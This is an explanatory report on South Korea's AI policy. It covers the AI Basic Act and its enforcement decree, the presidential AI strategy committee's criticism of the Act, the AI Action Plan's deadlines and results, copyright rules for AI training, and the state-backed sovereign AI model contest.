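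Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* describes the ministry as reporting its draft to the committee, with "minimum necessary regulation" as the principle and a period of guidance before any fines. ITIF, however, counts the draft rules among four items the committee adopted that day. Either way, the members can hardly have influenced the text much, because the committee had only just opened and had no subcommittees yet. The ministry published the draft on 17 September.

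At an Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry representatives asked for a grace period of two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In April, lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a filed a bill to delay the Act by three years, but it found too little support in the Assembly's science committee. The National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay.

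The ministry settled on one year, during which it imposes no fines and investigates only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Companies' legal duties have still applied since 22 January 2026. One year from that date is January 2027, and the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension.

The ministry issued the final decree on 21 January 2026 and most of the guidelines the next day, when the Act took effect. Companies that wanted to comply from the start had at most a day to read the decree, so the year without fines seems more a necessity than a concession.

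### The committee's case against the Act

The sharpest official criticism of the Act came from the committee to which it had given a statutory basis. In item 34 of its draft AI Action Plan, published in December 2025, the committee wrote that the Act's regulatory provisions and the ministry's draft rules "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency", in Park's translation. The committee had considered asking for a delay but decided against it, partly because the government would have had to consult the Assembly. It described letting the Act take effect and then correcting it as the second-best option.

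Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, belongs to the committee's global cooperation subcommittee. The computer scientist Alice Oh, who chaired the subcommittee at the time, did much to shape item 34, and Park says its prototype was a draft from a group he had chaired at an academic association. He is therefore not neutral about the criticism, but he explains its main point well.

Suppose one company develops software for judging job applications, a second resells it, and a third uses it to hire people. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer and the hiring company, and protects the applicant. The Korean Act protects "users", and the ministry's guidelines count the hiring company as a user. The developer and the reseller must therefore protect the hiring company, which is often bigger than they are and could protect itself by contract. The Act gives the applicant little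 protection. It asks companies to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, but sets no fine for failing to do so.

The ministry chose this reading to spare the many firms in every industry that merely use AI, and it relied on guidelines because it didn't want to reopen the Act. It also narrowed high-impact AI mostly to fully automated systems, and said that few products apart from highly autonomous cars currently qualify. This greatly lightened the burden on industry. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the more natural reading of the Act would put duties on the hiring company. If a judge agrees with him, firms that the ministry reassured will have had obligations all along.

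In item 34 of the final plan, adopted in February 2026, the committee tells the ministry to amend the Act in four respects. The law should protect "affected persons" instead of users, and divide duties properly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. The ministry should also revise the labelling rules and clarify how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its product. A longer list of changes to the decree and guidelines includes removing general-purpose models from the high-impact category and reducing the burden on resellers.

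The committee has got little of this so far. The ministry has set up a task force on amending the Act, but the Assembly had already amended it in December, the same month as the draft plan, and left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged. In May 2026 the ministry published a revision of the decree, due to take effect on 21 July. Shin & Kim list its main points as help for people who have difficulty using AI, public purchasing, start-up funding and research institutes. These all carry out the December amendment, and none comes from item 34.

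Lawmakers have moved faster. They filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security. Another would classify software that assigns and manages workers as high-impact AI. A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party comes closest to what the committee wants. Under it, developers would put machine-readable marks on AI output, and companies offering services to the public would add labels that people can recognise. None of the bills that 안 describes would replace "user" with "affected person".

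### Should the committee have a say in regulation?

ITIF supports a presidential committee that sets the national strategy and steers money towards it, but it objects to Article 8. It argues that letting one general body tell ministries to change their rules creates a "de facto master regulator" that cannot match the health ministry's knowledge of medical AI or the financial regulator's knowledge of trading software. It wants the Assembly to remove that power and leave regulation to the specialised ministries.

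I think ITIF overrates the committee. It can make a ministry write a plan, but it can't investigate or fine anyone, and its most important intervention so far has produced a task force. ITIF should also welcome most of the committee's demands, since in item 34 the committee asks for fewer overlapping rules and for duties that fit the setting in which companies use AI. ITIF wrote in September 2025, before the committee had published any of this, and its worry may yet prove justified under a committee with different views. The main concern then would be the power to add duties under Article 34.

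Park also wants rules that differ by field, but he sees the science ministry as the danger. The part of the ministry in charge of AI grew out of the old telecoms regulator, and he argues that it chose a single law for all industries partly to extend its own authority. He proposes a stronger committee because, in his view, Korean ministries coordinate poorly, and letting each write its own rules will work only if somebody keeps those rules consistent.

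Companies and civil society groups object to the Act more than to the committee. Start-ups complain about the burden and say they were not prepared for it. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked for a clearer division of responsibility between AI developers and users. The ministry usually replies that the Act mainly promotes the industry and regulates only as much as necessary. That addresses the complaint about burden but not the request for clearer responsibilities.

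Civil society groups wanted a law closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI, and said when the Act took effect that it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The committee agrees with them that the Act should protect affected people, but they may be less happy with Park's proposals. He would remove most duties that apply while a system is in use, such as real-time human oversight, and rely on the laws of each sector. He would also begin compulsory impact assessments with public bodies, which must carry them out from 28 February 2027 under a separate law on AI in administration. Private companies would follow later, so a job applicant rejected by a company's software would wait longer for this protection.

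### The framework of November 2026

The committee adopted a framework for AI legislation on 6 November to try to prevent more such problems before bills become law. The 477 bills behind it average about 16 a month, compared with fewer than four a month in the previous Assembly. The count includes every bill that mentions AI, so many probably deal mainly with something else. Even so, few companies could keep track of that many proposals.

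The framework sorts AI laws into four fields: developing the technology, spreading its use, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. Ha told the meeting that he wanted companies to be able to predict the law and the public to feel safe, the Electronic Times reported. The preference for amending existing laws does not extend to defence and national security. The AI Basic Act does not cover these areas, so the government will seek separate legislation for them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

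In other fields, the choice between amending the Basic Act and amending a sector's own law matters because it can determine which ministry enforces a rule. The science ministry would enforce a new rule on medical AI if it were in the Basic Act, while the health ministry would enforce it if it were in medical law. ITIF and Park would both choose medical law, but the framework's first principle is to put the Basic Act at the centre.

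The framework also covers only part of the Assembly's work. Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6 percent of South Korea's primary laws. Ministries influence many more, because they often pass their drafts to friendly lawmakers, who can file them without the public notice and impact assessment that a government bill requires. If ministries also apply the framework to those drafts, it could considerably reduce the number of bills.

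## The AI Action Plan and the state-backed Korean AI models

At the committee's first meeting in September 2024, the science ministry announced that South Korea would aim to have ten AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) and 200,000 people trained in AI by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"*. The ministry also wanted to bring AI into eight major industries and 18 public services. It expected an economic effect of 310 trillion won by 2026, almost five times what companies had just pledged to invest.

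A full strategy was supposed to follow, and later in 2024 the ministry said the committee would finish it by the end of March 2025 (The Korea Times' *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year*). It seems never to have appeared. Yoon declared martial law in December, and the committee's February meeting dealt with separate plans for computing power, start-ups and data. Lee's committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) later wrote a short history of its own AI Action Plan, starting with the committee's first meeting on 8 September 2025 and mentioning no earlier strategy.

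### A plan made of deadlines

At that meeting the members agreed on three "policy axes": building up the AI industry, spreading AI through the economy and government, and contributing to a "global AI basic society", in which AI helps secure everyone's welfare, work and education. They divided the axes into 12 fields, from computing power to defence and foreign cooperation. Subcommittees and task forces of outside experts then wrote the tasks in about 100 meetings over three months and consulted the council of chief AI officers.

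The committee presented a draft with 98 tasks on 15 December and took comments until 4 January, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day* reported. It briefed 330 organisations and received 559 opinions from the public. The cabinet discussed the plan on 10 February 2026, and the committee adopted it at its second plenary on 25 February. The final version has 99 tasks, one more than the draft, though the consultation may have changed the wording a good deal.

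The 99 tasks contain 326 recommendations, which name the ministry responsible and usually the quarter in which it must finish. The science ministry leads 121 of them, more than a third. The education ministry leads 32, the industry ministry 31, the interior ministry 25 and the defence ministry 23. The committee itself is responsible for nine.

Although the plan runs to 2028, more than four-fifths of the recommendations were due in 2026. Ministries had to complete 81 by the end of March, less than five weeks after the committee adopted the plan, and another 185 by the end of the year. The other 60 are due in 2027 or later. Lim, then the vice chair, said in December that speed was crucial and that many tasks followed a "funnel strategy", meaning that ministries had to settle a particular question with each other within a set time.

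Many recommendations in the AI Action Plan are to write a plan, a roadmap or a bill. The science ministry, for example, had until mid-2026 to write a general plan for building data centres. A ministry can meet such a deadline without anything changing outside the government, so even meeting every deadline would be little evidence of the Action Plan's effect.

### What became of the deadlines

Task 13 is to set up a "national superintelligence research institute" to work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) and whatever comes after it. The committee argued that state laboratories, companies and universities were each doing small amounts of this research, with no long-term national investment. The science ministry was to agree with the Ministry of Planning and Budget on the institute's funding, staff, independence and any changes in the law by the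 end of June 2026, and to open it by the end of December.

Six months was very little time to open an institute that might first need a new law. The institute is missing from both the committee's first-year results in September and the reported decisions of its November plenary. The ministry has a few weeks left, but looks unlikely to open it by the end of the year. The plenary did approve a task force on superintelligence, which is to find ten additions to the Action Plan by June 2027. The task force could be preparation for the institute or a substitute for it.

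Ha promised in his inaugural speech to check personally whether the plan led to real projects, iNews24 reported, but the committee does not seem to have published how many deadlines were met. On 8 September 2026, after every deadline from the first half of the year had passed, the committee presented its results by field (Financial News' *Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026)). Comparing some of these results with the plan gives a partial picture of progress.

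| Recommendation | Responsible | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for reporting and fixing security flaws | Committee | March 2026 | Approved on 25 February |
| "K-Moonshot" strategy for AI in science | Science ministry | March 2026 | Draft approved on 25 February |
| National institute for AI in science | Science ministry | March 2026 | Launched by September |
| Manufacturing AI 2030 strategy | Industry ministry | March 2026 | Finished by September |
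| AI plan for transport and logistics | Land ministry | September 2026 | Still in preparation on 8 September |
| Superintelligence research institute | Science ministry | December 2026 | No reported opening by early December |

These rows cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because most come from the committee's own list of achievements. The first two were also easy to meet, since the members approved both documents at the meeting where they adopted the plan. The committee describes most items on its list as strategies or launches that it "supported", so it is unclear how much the ministries responsible would have done without it.

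The committee's contribution is clearer on problems that cut across ministries. In September 2025 a fire struck the National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's computer systems. President Lee ordered a fundamental overhaul, and the committee formed a task force four days after the fire. Lee Jin-ho of Digital Today reported that the committee decided at its February plenary to close the service's Daejeon centre by 2030 and to build backup systems in 2026 for 134 of the service's 693 systems. In a smaller achievement, the committee got the interior and culture ministries to agree to restrict attachments in HWP, an older Korean document format, on government systems, and it is promoting open formats instead, according to Digital Today.

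### Use first, pay later

Task 32 caused a dispute between AI companies and creators. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. Korean law has a fair-use clause, but the committee considered it too vague for companies to know whether training is legal. Companies therefore need each owner's consent, which small companies can hardly afford to seek. The culture ministry was preparing guidelines on fair use, but the committee doubted that these would completely remove the uncertainty and legal risk. It proposed letting developers use works first and pay for them later.

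Creators would understandably object, because being able to refuse beforehand also lets them name a price. A novelist who finds out afterwards has to show that a company used the book and then bargain over something the company already has.

In the final plan, the committee limits the idea to works with no established market. Companies should buy licences for news, books and broadcasts, where the owners are known and collecting societies can negotiate for them. Owners of other works should get a simple way to mark them as closed to AI training. Developers may train on works that are unmarked or whose owners can't be identified, provided they obtained the works lawfully and are open about their training data. Owners would share in the revenue later.

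This is a reasonable answer for works whose owners nobody can find, since requiring prior consent would make those works unusable. It is weaker for owners who can be found but have no organisation behind them. An amateur photographer, for example, would have to know that the mark exists and put it on every picture.

The committee also asked the science ministry to submit a bill by the end of 2026 that would let developers train models on copyrighted works under fair use if the models serve a wide public interest. The committee cited the sovereign AI models as an example, which are general-purpose models that Korean companies develop with state support. Creators have good reason to watch this bill closely, because the developers include LG and SK Telecom, which could presumably afford licences.

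Both the culture ministry's reform and the science ministry's bill require "sufficient agreement" between AI companies and creators. In May 2026 the committee announced that it had agreed with the two ministries on four core tasks, after an open meeting with the associations concerned and talks between ministers, Digital Today reported. A coordinating committee is meant to bring together ministries like these, one of which speaks for AI companies and the other for creators. But the four tasks are not yet law. The culture ministry was supposed to have an amendment to the Copyright Act before the National Assembly by the end of September.

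### From the "World Best LLM" to a national contest

The sovereign AI models began as an idea presented at Yoon's committee. On 20 February 2025 Lee Kyung-woo, who headed its support staff, told reporters about a project called "World Best LLM", named for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The government planned to hold a contest within three months, open to companies of any size, and give the winners GPUs, data and money for researchers. It aimed to have an elite team by the end of 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Team to Develop Korean-Style ChatGPT to Open Applications*, the government would have the models evaluated on global platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share and compare them. Lee Kyung-woo said recognition by developers worldwide was what mattered.

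Under President Lee, the science ministry turned the idea into the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo". The ministry chose five teams in 2025 and planned to eliminate teams in rounds. LG AI Research got the best benchmark score in the first round. By the second round, two of the five teams had left and the start-up Motif Technologies had joined, so four teams competed.

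Benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) counted for 40 of the 100 points in that round. Of these, 25 came from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis and 15 from a Korean state agency's tests. The index combines nine tests of skills such as coding, office work and scientific reasoning. Experts' scores counted for 35 points and users' scores for 25, including 10 from ordinary citizens. The table combines the index results from iNews24 with the full scores in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

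| Team | Global index | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, the Korean model with the best score on the global index (이 (2026), *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*). Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif had done worse on usability, which carried considerable weight (정 (2026), *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*).

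The figures support Ryu's claim. Without the users' points, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have finished last. The scoring also reduced Motif's 12-point lead over SK Telecom on the index to about three points in the final score, while Motif scored five points lower than SK Telecom among users.

Listening to users is defensible, because companies can tune a model to do well on particular tests and the state presumably wants models that people will actually use. The ministry also says it worked out the criteria with the teams and none objected to the final version. But the original aim was global recognition, and only a quarter of the points came from a global comparison. The ministry didn't help its case by at first announcing only which teams had passed. It published all the scores nine days later, after Motif had asked for them and the other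 teams had agreed.

SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are now in the last round. According to 안 (2026), *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, the ministry promised them more B200 GPUs. It plans to choose the final two at the end of 2026 (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 '통과'…모티프 '탈락'*), a year later than Yoon's officials had hoped to have their elite team.

The committee gave the project its first public platform, but the science ministry has run it, including the selection criteria and the GPUs. In the Action Plan, the committee focuses more on how other ministries should use the finished models. For example, it asked the health ministry to plan an open-source medical model based on a sovereign one by mid-2026.

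### Ha's call for a review

Thirteen days after Motif's elimination, Ha questioned the project at his first press conference as vice chair. He wanted to review whether it was still true to its purpose, whether it remained viable, and how Korean developers could narrow the gap with the world's best models. Nam reported that critics were already asking how the ministry evaluated the models and what would happen to the winners. Ha suggested that the committee's experts could identify the weaknesses, and left open whether to start a new project or improve the existing one.

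He did not want South Korea to give up on its own models. He pointed to June 2026, when the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and warned that such controls could return at any time. A country without access to the best models might fall behind in many other areas besides AI.

This is a strong argument for having some domestic capability, particularly in defence, where losing a foreign model overnight could be dangerous. It is a weaker argument for any particular Korean model, which would be a poor replacement if it were far behind the foreign one. Domestic models also would not make the country independent, since the teams train on American GPUs. Still, a finished model keeps working if the supply of new chips stops, whereas a foreign company can switch off access to a model it hosts.

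Ha's intervention also differed less from the ministry's position than it sounded. On the day it eliminated Motif, the ministry had said it was discussing a support scheme for top-level Korean models that would go beyond its existing methods. In November Bae, the science minister, still spoke of building world-class AI on the models already developed, which suggests he wants to extend the project rather than replace it.

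### Partners abroad and seven task forces

The last of the Action Plan's 12 fields is international. The committee wants to promote Korean proposals at the United Nations and at AI summits, starting with the AI initiative of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. It also proposed a special district in South Korea as an AI hub for the Asia-Pacific region. The government is now planning a "Global AI Hub", a campus where staff of international organisations would work on problems such as climate, health and food. This plan may be the proposed district under a new name. Incheon wants to host the campus and expects the government to choose a site around February 2027, according to 김 (2026), *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*.

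Several ministries had been handling cooperation with other countries separately. On 2 December 2026 Ha opened a task force to coordinate it, with 14 committee members and officials from seven ministries at the first meeting. 김 (2026), in *국가AI전략위, 글로벌 AI 협력 TF 출범…해외시장·기술주권 확보 추진*, reported that the task force will draw up a "menu" of what South Korea can offer in six areas, including AI safety, health and robots, and then choose partner countries and joint projects. It will also set rules on what technology to share, because partners could leak it or run into export controls. Its outside members include Alice Oh, who helped shape the committee's criticism of the AI Basic Act, and an executive from SK Telecom. The government wants to take proposals to the G20, the OECD, APEC and an AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

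This is one of the seven task forces that the committee approved at its third plenary on 6 November, along with the framework for AI legislation. At the same meeting, it approved wider use of an interior ministry system that lets 848 public bodies find and share data. Ha said in August that the committee should move from setting strategy to producing results that people can feel (Jie (2026), *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*). The task forces are his main means of doing so. He directly oversees those on international cooperation, superintelligence and opportunities for young people. The others deal with cybersecurity, culture, training data, and combinations of Korean models and chips.

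As 김 describes them, some of their targets are much more demanding than others. The models and chips task force must test at least ten pairings of Korean AI models and NPUs, develop three services and deploy them in at least five places. The cybersecurity group has until March 2027 to produce a system for checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in AI data centres. The training data group only has to produce a plan for obtaining at least a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models learn from.
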